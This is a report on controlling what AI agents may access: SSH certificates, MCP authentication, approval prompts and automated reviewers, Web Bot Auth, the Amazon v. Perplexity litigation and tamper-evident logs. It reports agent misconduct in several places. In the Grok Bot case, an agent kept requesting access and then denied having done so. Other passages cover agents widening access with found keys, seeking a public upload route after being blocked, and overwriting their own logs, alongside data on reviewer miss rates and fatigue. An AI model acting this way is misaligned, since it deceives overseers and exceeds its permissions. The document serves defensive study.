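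A forced command is only as restrictive as the program it runs. If `update-report-tool` installs any file the agent uploads, the agent can run any code by putting it in the update. The program needs to check that the file comes from a source the broker trusts.

The broker could also require every login to pass through a jump host, a machine that sits between the internet and the broker's other computers. The jump host gives the broker one place to check certificates, log connections and cut them off. This works only if the other machines refuse direct logins. The freight company could run a jump host too, as long as its egress rules block SSH by any other route.

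A jump host's records depend on how it forwards the connection. OpenSSH's usual method carries an encrypted session through to the far machine, so the jump host can log which machines connected and for how long, but none of the commands. To record commands, the agent's session has to end at the jump host, which then opens a second session to the far machine. Because the jump host can then read everything the agent types and needs its own access to the machines behind it, it becomes a valuable target, like a gateway that decrypts web traffic.

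### Revocation, and jobs that keep running

The simplest way to end an agent's access is to stop issuing credentials and let the old ones expire. Carleton's design works this way. In its example the platform's signed statement lasts five minutes. If access tokens last ten, a retired agent could use its last statement just before it expires and keep access for up to fifteen minutes in total:

remaining access ≤ lifetime of the statement + lifetime of the access token

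Shorter lifetimes reduce this period, but then the agent has to renew more often, and an outage at the authorization server stops work sooner.

Kasselman and colleagues also describe signals that one system can send to others when someone revokes a permission. The recipients must stop relying on tokens and earlier decisions that are no longer valid, and should cut back access, for example by ending open sessions. @IT describes a related industry project in which ending an employee's session also cuts off the agents acting for that employee across all participating online services. These signals help only if the receiving service is set up to act on them. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time will accept a revoked token until it expires.

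None of this necessarily stops work that has already begun. Suppose the agent starts the update on the broker's machine at 2:00, and at 2:04 an employee notices that it is installing the wrong version. The broker revokes the certificate, which prevents new logins, but the open session continues because OpenSSH checks certificates at login. Even if an administrator closes the session, a program running in the background may continue, and a scheduled task that the update created will run again the next night.

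Web services have the same problem. Once the broker's service accepts a request and queues the job, the job may no longer need the agent's token.

To stop the work, someone with control of the broker's machine has to find and end the programs, remove any scheduled tasks, and replace any other credentials the job could have copied. The freight company can't do this once its access is gone. The broker could prepare by running updates under a time limit and giving each job a label that matches the certificate. An operator also needs to know whom to call at the broker in the middle of the night.

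### Servers that never ask, and keys that always work

The charting package comes from a server that gives files to anyone, so the server doesn't require a grant. The freight company could issue one internally and have its gateway check it before the download. That would record the task and the person who approved it, which OpenShell's log does not. But the gateway would still do the blocking, so the grant would add to the allowlist without replacing it. Under separate proposals, agents would sign their requests to public websites, and the signatures would identify the caller to the site's owner without showing that the caller has permission.

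Many services built for agents don't require credentials either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard, introduced by Anthropic, for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers, 3,233 of which let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers sampled in the study were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 customer records from a system its owner had meant to be internal.

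The claim that 53% of MCP servers rely on static keys comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025). Skverer works for Astrix, which sells products for managing such credentials. The study used a language model to read the README files (introductory instructions) of 5,205 GitHub projects. About 30% of the projects were not real MCP servers, so the percentages probably describe some 3,600 projects. They also describe published software, which may differ from what companies run. The model couldn't identify the credential type in 26.4% of cases, so the true share of static keys could be well above 53%.

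Two later studies looked at live servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 380 of 414 internet-facing servers lacked OAuth, a much larger share than Zhou and colleagues found.

| Study | What it counted | OAuth | Static key or token | No authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skverer | README files of open-source projects | 8.5% | 53% | About 12% mention no credentials |
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 live remote servers | 30.45% | 29.00% | 40.55% |
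| *Exposed by Design* | 414 live servers | 8.2% | Not counted separately | Not counted separately |

The samples differ too much to show a trend, but in all three only a minority of servers used OAuth. A server that accepts OAuth logins may also still rely on a static key. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) notes that many of these servers pass requests on to another company's service, and some of those services don't support OAuth. In those cases, the agent presents a short-lived token to the MCP server, which then uses a permanent key to access the other service.

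Using OAuth doesn't guarantee that a service checks grants properly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each, some serious enough to let an attacker take over accounts. They had to exclude another 316 because strict company access controls kept outsiders from testing them, and those servers may well be better run.

Static keys undermine the grant requirement when an agent can find them. Skverer reports that 79% of the servers using API keys read them from environment variables, which a program normally passes on to any program it starts. According to @IT, NIST warned in August 2026 that agents might find credentials left in their surroundings and use them to widen their own access. If a service still accepts an old key, an agent can use it to log in without a grant, and the service's log will show an ordinary successful login.

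The freight company's two-year-old delivery key is an example. The broker could introduce ten-minute certificates with a forced command, and the company could give its agent a proper identity. But if the new host has a copy of the old key, the agent can log in with it and run any command the account allows until the broker's administrator deletes the key.

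## The case for having a person or a second model approve new contacts

Allowlists and grants can go wrong when an agent does something nobody foresaw, such as contacting an unfamiliar server or using a familiar one for a new purpose. For example, the freight company's old delivery key would let its agent install software, which nobody considered when the broker accepted the key. The case for review is that a person or a second model that knows the task should judge each such contact when it comes up, because refusing them all stops useful work and allowing them all gives up control.

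OpenAI (2026) describes a policy for its own staff's use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks a few others, such as pastebin.com, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The approver can be the employee who set the task, an administrator or a second AI model.

### What the approver sees and what a yes covers

When OpenShell blocks an unlisted connection, its approval screen shows the host, port, program and, if available, the web request's method and path, according to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*. For the charting package's installation script, the approver would see Python trying to connect to stats.example.net on port 443. These details don't include the task or the reason for the request. The approver can press one key to approve the request, another to reject it, or a third to approve all pending requests after a confirmation.

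OpenShell can also let the agent request access, though this feature is off by default. According to NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*, an agent that has been refused access drafts a narrow rule, such as permission for one program to update one folder of a GitHub repository. A developer outside the sandbox approves the rule or rejects it with a reason, which the agent can use to revise the rule. The agent also explains its request, but the developer approves only the rule itself, which is a sensible precaution because injected text could have shaped the explanation. The log records the refusal, the proposal and the decision.

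Prompts that show a command can be harder to judge. Uninformative prompts contributed to the damage in 31 of the 290 reports of agents damaging files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. The system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) first runs the command in a sandbox and reports its effects. In one test, a database update also deleted three tables, and the report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. A sandbox run is less useful for the second half of the freight company's task because it can't safely include changes to the broker's machine.

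An approval can also cover much more than the request that prompted it.

| Approval | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, "allow once" | Requests already waiting for the same host, protocol and port | After that group of requests |
| Codex, "allow for session" | All later requests to the same host, protocol and port | At the end of the session |
| OpenShell, approve | The proposed rule | When someone destroys the sandbox |
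| Codex, user overrides an automated refusal | One exact action | After one retry |

The first two rows come from *Agent IDE*, a third-party copy of Codex's source code. Under its rules, an employee who allows github.com for a session to download a file has also allowed later uploads there, unless another control stops them. The override in the last row is much narrower. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the retry still goes through the automated reviewer, which can refuse it again.

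If nobody answers an approval request, OpenShell keeps the connection blocked. Codex doesn't run an action when its automated reviewer times out, and it tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. Refusing by default is safer, but an overnight job that needs an unexpected server will fail if nobody is available to approve it, so the operator has to approve or reject as many contacts as possible beforehand.

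### Grok Bot's 31 requests

In November 2026, the security company NewCore reported that two Grok Bot agents had sought access that nobody had asked for. NewCore's employees had connected Grok Bot, xAI's workplace agent, to services such as Gmail, Slack and GitHub. NewCore routes such agents' requests through its own gateway, which asks the user to approve each one and rejects any that goes unanswered for three minutes. Over five days, the two agents made 31 requests without their owners' approval, and the gateway blocked them all, according to Cybernews' *Grok Bot kept trying to access company data*.

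Some requests came while the owners' laptops were off. Grok Bot could send them because it runs on its own cloud computer, as eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* describes. In one afternoon, an employee had rejected four offers from the agent to perform recurring tasks, and the agent had said it would stop offering. The next morning it tried to reach the connected services again. When an employee asked about the activity, the agent said it had made no requests and had been idle overnight.

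NewCore says xAI confirmed that the requests came from a built-in background check-in feature, not a software vulnerability. The feature lets Grok Bot check connected services without waiting for a message. xAI has since added a setting that lets organisations turn off the check-ins, but they remain on by default.

An allowlist probably wouldn't have stopped these requests, because the employees had connected the services themselves. A standing grant might also have allowed them. The gateway stopped them because it required new approval each time.

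NewCore has a commercial interest in the story. It raised $66 million for identity systems for AI agents, according to Crestvale Newsroom's *NewCore raises $66M for AI agent IDs*. The new setting at xAI makes the basic account credible, but the details come from NewCore. Cybernews doesn't say how many of the 31 requests a person rejected and how many expired. If most expired, the case is better evidence for refusing by default than for human judgement.

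### How carefully people review

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so high approval rates don't prove carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they do refuse some kinds of request.

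Anthropic also ran a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. At some point in each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than they would be on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to support a switch to automated review. Even so, the refusal rate in ordinary use could be much higher than 13.6% and still be low.

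People did better in an experiment with plain-language prompts and a much shorter session, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget, went beyond the assigned task.

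| How participants gave permission | Average prompts | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve or deny every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Decide only what a model passed on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Write rules first, then decide what the rules left open | 10.9 | About 40% |

In the second group, the model referred all seven overreaching actions to participants, so every failure there was a person's decision. Cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter, which suggests that fatigue is only part of the problem. Some of the requests probably seemed helpful. In that group, 84% of participants let the assistant call the airport, although nobody had asked for a call.

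People in the third group could have decided in advance, but they chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules. They then approved about two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Their reluctance to decide in advance supports the case for review, but their approval of so many overreaching actions weakens it. Yan added some participants to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison with the other two groups isn't fully randomised.

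Frequent prompts also lead people to stop reviewing. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI let it run any command that begins with "python". That rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can contact any server the network allows.

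Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to work out what fatigue would mean for an approval system. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is perfect up to that point, catches 60% after 45 requests, and never falls below 20%. On a set of 125 mostly difficult actions, sending 64% of them to this reviewer let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending all of them let 57% through. The simulation assumes that people tire in this way, so it can't show that they do. It does show that, if they do, asking about everything can be less safe than asking about some things.

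An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one harmful request among many harmless ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down.

Isolation is the most direct way to reduce permission prompts, because an agent confined to safe files and servers needs to ask less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that isolation cut these prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Isolation and review by a person or second model therefore work best together.

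### What automated reviewers catch

Claude Code and Codex can send approval requests to a second model instead of a person. This has been the default in Claude Code on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas without the reviewer it would have interrupted people 720 times.

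The two reviewers receive different evidence. Claude Code's reviewer gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and the results because they may contain injected instructions. Without the results, the reviewer may have no record of where a detail came from. If the charting package's documentation names the download server, the reviewer receives only a request to contact a server that the user never mentioned. Codex's reviewer does receive tool results, which give it more context but also expose it to more text that an attacker could have written.

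The published miss rates depend heavily on the test.

| Reviewer | Test | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what users authorised | 17% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | The commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7%, down from 12% | Anthropic |
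| Codex | Synthetic cases of going beyond the user's request | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 17% figure is probably the most relevant to a well-meaning agent, because it comes from real sessions. It reflects about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the branch's history. The freight company's instruction to "update the reporting tool" is just as vague, and a reviewer could easily take it as permission to log in to the broker's machine.

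Ambiguous instructions may be much harder still. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports an 81% miss rate in an independent test of 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Many of the risky changes were file edits, which Claude Code allows inside a project without calling the reviewer, so the miss rate reflects which actions the reviewer checks as well as how well it judges them. Codex's reviewer has a similar limit. It checks only actions that need approval, which excludes requests to servers the sandbox already allows.

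False alarms are rare in the makers' own tests. Claude Code's reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. A fast first check flags 8.5% of harmless calls, and a slower second check clears most of them. The second check also clears some dangerous calls, which raises the miss rate on the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%. Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. That implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9% if the users were right, which is doubtful given how people review requests.

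Automation can also be too strict. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that decide which permissions a task needs. One model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another did so in 11%.

### When improper contacts are rare

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly every contact is legitimate. Suppose a large operator's agents make 10,000 new contacts a day, 10 of them improper. Suppose also that an automated reviewer catches 90% of the improper contacts and wrongly stops 1% of the rest.

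| | Stopped | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 improper contacts | 9 | 1 |
| 9,990 proper contacts | About 100 | About 9,890 |

The reviewer stops about 109 contacts, of which only 9, or roughly one in twelve, are improper. If a person checked all 10,000 instead, at ten seconds each, it would take almost 28 hours.

The operator could have a person check only the 109 contacts that the reviewer refused, with the power to overrule it. This person could approve up to 100 legitimate contacts, but would also let through about 4 of the 9 improper ones if they did as well as Yan's second group, who blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions that a model passed on to them. Letting every refusal stand would be safer, but more work would be lost.

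The person's time is better used on contacts that could do serious harm. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 contacts send company data out or log in to change something, including 8 of the 10 improper ones. The same reviewer would stop about 12 of the 500, about 7 of them improper, and a person can read 12 requests a day carefully. Among the other 9,500 contacts, the reviewer would stop about 97, only about 2 of them improper. Those contacts can stay blocked while the agent looks for another way, and a person needs to hear about one only if the task can't continue.

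When an agent's first method fails, the alternative it tries also needs review, because it may be worse. In a case Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the automated reviewer blocked the attempt.

By this reasoning, a person should review contacts that send out confidential data, use a stored credential in a new way, change someone else's system or can't be undone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has similarly argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to people. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to systems in live use.

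A model can approve the freight company's charting download, but a person should approve the login to the broker's machine. It is best to ask that person before the run starts, with a plan that names the machine and the change, because users seem to scrutinise plans more than approval prompts. Even careful approval would give only the company's permission, and the broker would not have agreed to the login.

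## The case for leaving permission to the server's owner

The broker owns the machine, so the freight company can only use its rules and reviewers to decide whether its agent may try to log in. The broker decides the rest, since it has to repair the machine if an update goes wrong and knows things the company doesn't, such as which other customers rely on the machine.

This view is hard to apply because most owners have never said anything about AI agents. The people who configure an agent have to infer an owner's wishes from signals meant for human visitors, search engines and ordinary programs.

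### How owners say yes and no

A login requirement is the clearest of the owner's signals about access, since it keeps out everyone without an account. But a working login doesn't show which uses the owner agreed to unless it comes with a stated scope.

A rate limit caps how many requests a visitor may make in a given time. Staying under it limits the load on the server but doesn't show that the owner welcomes the visit. Servers often count requests by network address, so a company with agents on fifty rented hosts could burden a small server without any one host exceeding the limit.

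Terms of use can ban agents, but they bind only those who have agreed to them. Amazon's customers accept its Conditions of Use, but perhaps nobody at the freight company has ever opened the package server's terms. The company could reasonably argue that it never agreed to them, although that argument gets much weaker once the server's owner has written to complain.

A website can also publish a file called robots.txt, which contains requests to automated visitors. These two lines ask all of them to stay out of one folder:

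```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /reports/
```

A robots.txt file can't stop anyone from accessing a site, and the IETF's 2022 standard for it states that its rules are not a form of access authorization. To enforce those rules, a site needs something like the web application firewalls described in *FP-Agent* (2026), which can block or slow AI traffic. Compliance is also patchy, according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), a large study cited in *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026).

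Site owners wrote these files mainly for search engine crawlers, and people disagree about whether they apply to an agent that fetches one page at a user's request. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol for consent and payment designed for agents. Several other proposals exist, so an owner can't yet know which file a visiting agent will read.

Often the owner has published no rules on access. On a public website, that normally counts as permission to look. The robots.txt standard lets crawlers visit everything if the file is missing, and in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) a US appeals court held that collecting data from pages open to everyone probably doesn't break the federal hacking law. On a machine behind a login, a lack of rules can't reasonably count as permission. The agent can therefore download the charting package without asking, but it needs the broker's agreement before it updates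 anything.

### How an agent can identify itself

An owner who wants to treat agents differently from people first has to recognise them. The oldest method is to check the "user-agent string", which a web request normally includes to name the program making it, but a program can put any name there. *FP-Agent* reports that many agents work through a browser based on Chromium, the open-source software behind Google's Chrome, so their strings look like those of ordinary browsers.

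An operator can also publish the network addresses that its agents use. Addresses are harder to fake than names, but on a cloud platform they belong to the cloud company, and little links them to the customer who rents them. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge (Meunier and Major, 2026, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*), so a freight company is unlikely to do it.

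Meunier works for Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of many websites, and Major works for Google. Their document is a draft for the IETF's Web Bot Auth working group, and it sets out a third method, in which the operator signs its agents' web requests with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own website. The server doesn't need any earlier relationship with the operator, so the method suits a first contact. Here is a signed request for the charting package, adapted from the draft, with the key's fingerprint and the signature shortened:

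```
GET /charts-2.1.tar.gz HTTP/1.1
Host: charts.example.com
Signature-Agent: sig="https://agents.freight.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
                 "signature-agent";key="sig");
                 created=1796464800;expires=1796465100;
                 keyid="NFcWBst6...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig=:c2lnbmF0...:
```

The process has six steps:

1. Before the run, the freight company creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a directory at a standard location on agents.freight.example.
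2. When the agent asks for the file, the software that sends the request collects the parts listed in `Signature-Input`: the method (GET), the host, the path and the directory's address. It signs them, together with the times of creation and expiry.
3. The package server reads the directory's address from `Signature-Agent`. So far this is only a claim, because the sender can put any address there.
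4. If the server doesn't already have the company's keys, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection. It should limit the size of the download and the time it waits, in case a hostile sender has named an address that will cause trouble.
5. The server selects the key that matches `keyid`, then checks the signature and the expiry time, which in this example is five minutes after creation.
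6. The server classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" covers cases where it couldn't get enough information, for example because the directory was offline. The owner decides how to treat each class.

The owner can now trace log entries to the freight company and not just to its cloud provider. The owner can also recognise the operator on its next visit, even from a different host, and set one rate limit for all fifty hosts.

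### What a signature leaves open

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at that address signed those parts of the request. Meunier and Major say it doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether the owner has authorised the request. A dishonest operator can abandon one address and set up another. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that a simple script can use an agent's identity, so the signature doesn't prove that an AI model took part.

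The draft also permits weak signatures. An operator may sign only the host name and the directory's address, and anyone who copies that signature can reuse it for any request to the same host until it expires. The draft recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours. Signing the method and path, as in the example, reduces the risk, but the content of an upload stays unprotected unless the operator also signs a digest of it. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the public key from the directory and wait for servers to refresh their copies.

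Cloudflare already recognises signed traffic through its Signed agents programme, and other bot-detection companies have started to support the method. The IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a companion draft, describes a card on which an operator can state an agent's purpose and expected request rate. But the work is behind schedule. The group's specifications were due by April 30, 2026, according to *web-bot-auth*, a guide on a personal blog, and the main document was still a working draft in September.

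Most web requests carry no signature, so the owner learns nothing from a missing one. The sender could be a person, an old program, or an agent whose operator has never heard of the scheme. *FP-Agent* concludes that agents which don't identify themselves make voluntary systems ineffective. That is right about agents that hide, but a careful operator still benefits from being recognisable, because the owner can contact the operator before blocking the agent.

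Web Bot Auth covers only web requests. For an SSH login to the broker's machine, the label in a short-lived certificate can identify the agent instead.

### Unauthorised access when nobody chose the target

The main hacking laws in the US and the UK, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Computer Misuse Act 1990, predate AI agents by decades. The table compares the US provision at issue in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity with the UK's basic offence.

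| | US Act | UK Act |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The person accesses a computer intentionally | The person intends to gain access and knows that it is unauthorised |
| Must the person have a particular computer in mind? | The Act doesn't say | No |
| Whose permission counts | The Act doesn't define "authorization", so courts decide | Anyone entitled to control that kind of access |
| Result required | The person obtains information; a private lawsuit usually also needs losses of at least $5,000 | None |

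The UK definition of permission comes close to stating the owner's case. Under that definition, the freight company's approval is not permission to access the broker's machine unless the company is entitled to control that access.

In the US, an important precedent is *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it accessed Facebook accounts with their holders' consent. According to *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), a summary by the law firm Jones Day, the appeals court held that Facebook could revoke Power's access despite that consent, and that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter.

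Both Acts apply to people and companies, so an agent can't commit the offence itself. Suppose the freight company's agent lacks a figure for the nightly report and uses a stored password to enter a shipping line's server that no employee had in mind. Because the connection came from the company's own host, it is easier to argue that the company accessed the server than to show who intended the access. A US court would have to decide whether someone who tells an agent to finish a report also intends whatever access the agent finds useful.

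Under the UK Act, the employee could be guilty even if they never thought of that particular server, but a prosecutor would have to prove that they intended some access they knew to be unauthorised. An employee who expected the agent to use only the company's own files probably committed no offence. The UK Act also covers reckless damage to computers, but only if the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised.

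Hacking law therefore helps server owners least when an agent's first access was unplanned. It helps more once someone at the company running the agent learns of the access, from the owner or from the company's own logs, and lets the agent continue. Civil claims, such as negligence or breach of contract, may not require intent.

### Amazon against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its Assistant to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site. The Ninth Circuit appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026) says that, before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not permit this.

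The dispute centred on identification. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter that it had repeatedly asked Perplexity to identify the agent and that Perplexity had refused. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's lawsuit, filed in November 2025, alleged that Comet sent the same user-agent string as Chrome, while other browsers with agents used their own. A distinct string would have let Amazon block the agent. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

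According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the district court put Amazon's refusal above its customers' consent when it granted the March injunction. The court noted that Amazon had told Perplexity in writing to stop.

On appeal, Perplexity argued that none of its computers had entered Amazon's, because everything passed through the user's machine. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, which, unlike Safari, acts autonomously.

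The Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity in August. It treated the Assistant as a mere tool because the Act applies to "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company. It also concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges worried that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. Courts read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, because only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and it was a site other than Amazon.

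Amazon asked for a new hearing, arguing that a user may say only "order paper towels" and Perplexity's system then picks Amazon, logs in with the user's stored credentials and clicks through the pages. In Amazon's view, that user never chose to visit its store, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. This is a fair objection to the court's reasoning, at least for requests that name no shop. The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

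The court kept its ruling narrow. It did not decide whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's servers itself, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. It noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon has since relied more on those terms. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the Conditions of Use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords.

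The next day, Amazon filed an amended complaint alleging that server evidence contradicted something Perplexity had told the appeals court. At a hearing on November 20, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On December 1, the judge cut part of the suit but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). Perplexity has a favourable appeal ruling on the injunction but still faces the lawsuit.

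### Why the user's permission might be enough

A customer who may log in to Amazon and compare prices arguably shouldn't need Amazon's consent to have software do it for them, just as people don't ask a website's permission to use a password manager. EFF, a digital rights group, supported Perplexity, arguing that users operate the tool. The American Civil Liberties Union also opposed Amazon's reading of the law in a joint brief described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

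Owners may also have commercial reasons to refuse. Amazon earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, and agents can bypass the ads. Amazon also has its own agents, and *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports that Perplexity told the appeals court Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote them. Amazon responds that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a refusal, as delivery apps do when a restaurant decides not to take part. Both companies are arguing for their own business, but Amazon has a real incentive to keep rivals out, whatever its security concerns.

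Compulsory identification can do harm, because a signature that lets a small site slow down a careless agent also lets a large site shut out every agent except its own. Sites can leave the checking to a company that handles their incoming traffic, such as Cloudflare. If most sites use the same few companies, those companies' policies could determine which agents can use much of the web.

Identification also weakens privacy. Meunier and Major acknowledge that signing reduces anonymity and warn against tying a key to one person. Even a company-wide key would let a competitor see which of its public pages the freight company's agents read, and how often.

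But under the argument from users' rights, an agent has no more access than its user. No employee of the freight company has permission to install software on the broker's machine, so the agent can't inherit that permission. Scale also matters, because an owner who lets a customer check one price hasn't necessarily agreed to a program that checks every price each hour.

One compromise would require agents to identify themselves on request and allow large sites to refuse them only for stated reasons, such as load or security. Web Bot Auth can support the identification requirement, although it leaves signing voluntary. The limit on refusals would probably need new legislation or action by a competition authority.

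### What evidence could settle

Good records would help resolve parts of this dispute by showing whether the user named the site or the agent picked it, which machine made the connection, and when the owner objected. Researchers could also measure how much load agents put on websites, and how often agents expose customers' data or buy the wrong thing compared with people doing the same tasks. It would also help to know which agents the large sites block, because a site's security argument is hard to believe if it blocks rivals' agents with clean records and admits its own agent with a worse one.

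Two people could agree on every fact about Comet and still disagree about how much control a shop should have over the way its customers use it, or how much anonymity people should give up so that owners can hold operators to account. The broker's machine is a much easier case, because it is private and the company only needs to phone its administrator for permission before the run.

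## The case for records the agent does not write

Suppose the broker's administrator agrees to the update by telephone and the agent installs it. A week later, an archived customs file turns out to be missing from the broker's machine. The freight company's harness log shows only an installation, and the broker cannot check whether the log is complete.

Firewalls, grants and reviewers all let some improper access through. On this view, an operator should expect such failures and keep a record that someone else can check. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly calls for auditability, meaning that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent did. It also says that organisations that deploy agents should protect their logs against tampering.

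Pirch and colleagues found that most of the general-purpose agents they studied write a simple log file that the agent's own tools can overwrite. In their tests, they tampered with the logs of three out of four agents.

### What a hash chain can show

A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing the data changes the code, and nobody can practically find different data that gives the same code. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry also covers the hash before it:

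hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means that the two pieces are joined together. A chained log of the update might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00 Log in to the broker's machine | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:01 Delete archive/october.csv | 7c1e | b94d |
| 3 | 02:03 Install version 2.1 | b94d | 20fa |

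If someone changes "Delete" to "List" in entry 2, that entry's hash becomes e3a8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b94d, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break. But a person who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute entry 3, and the chain then ends in 51c6 with no break.

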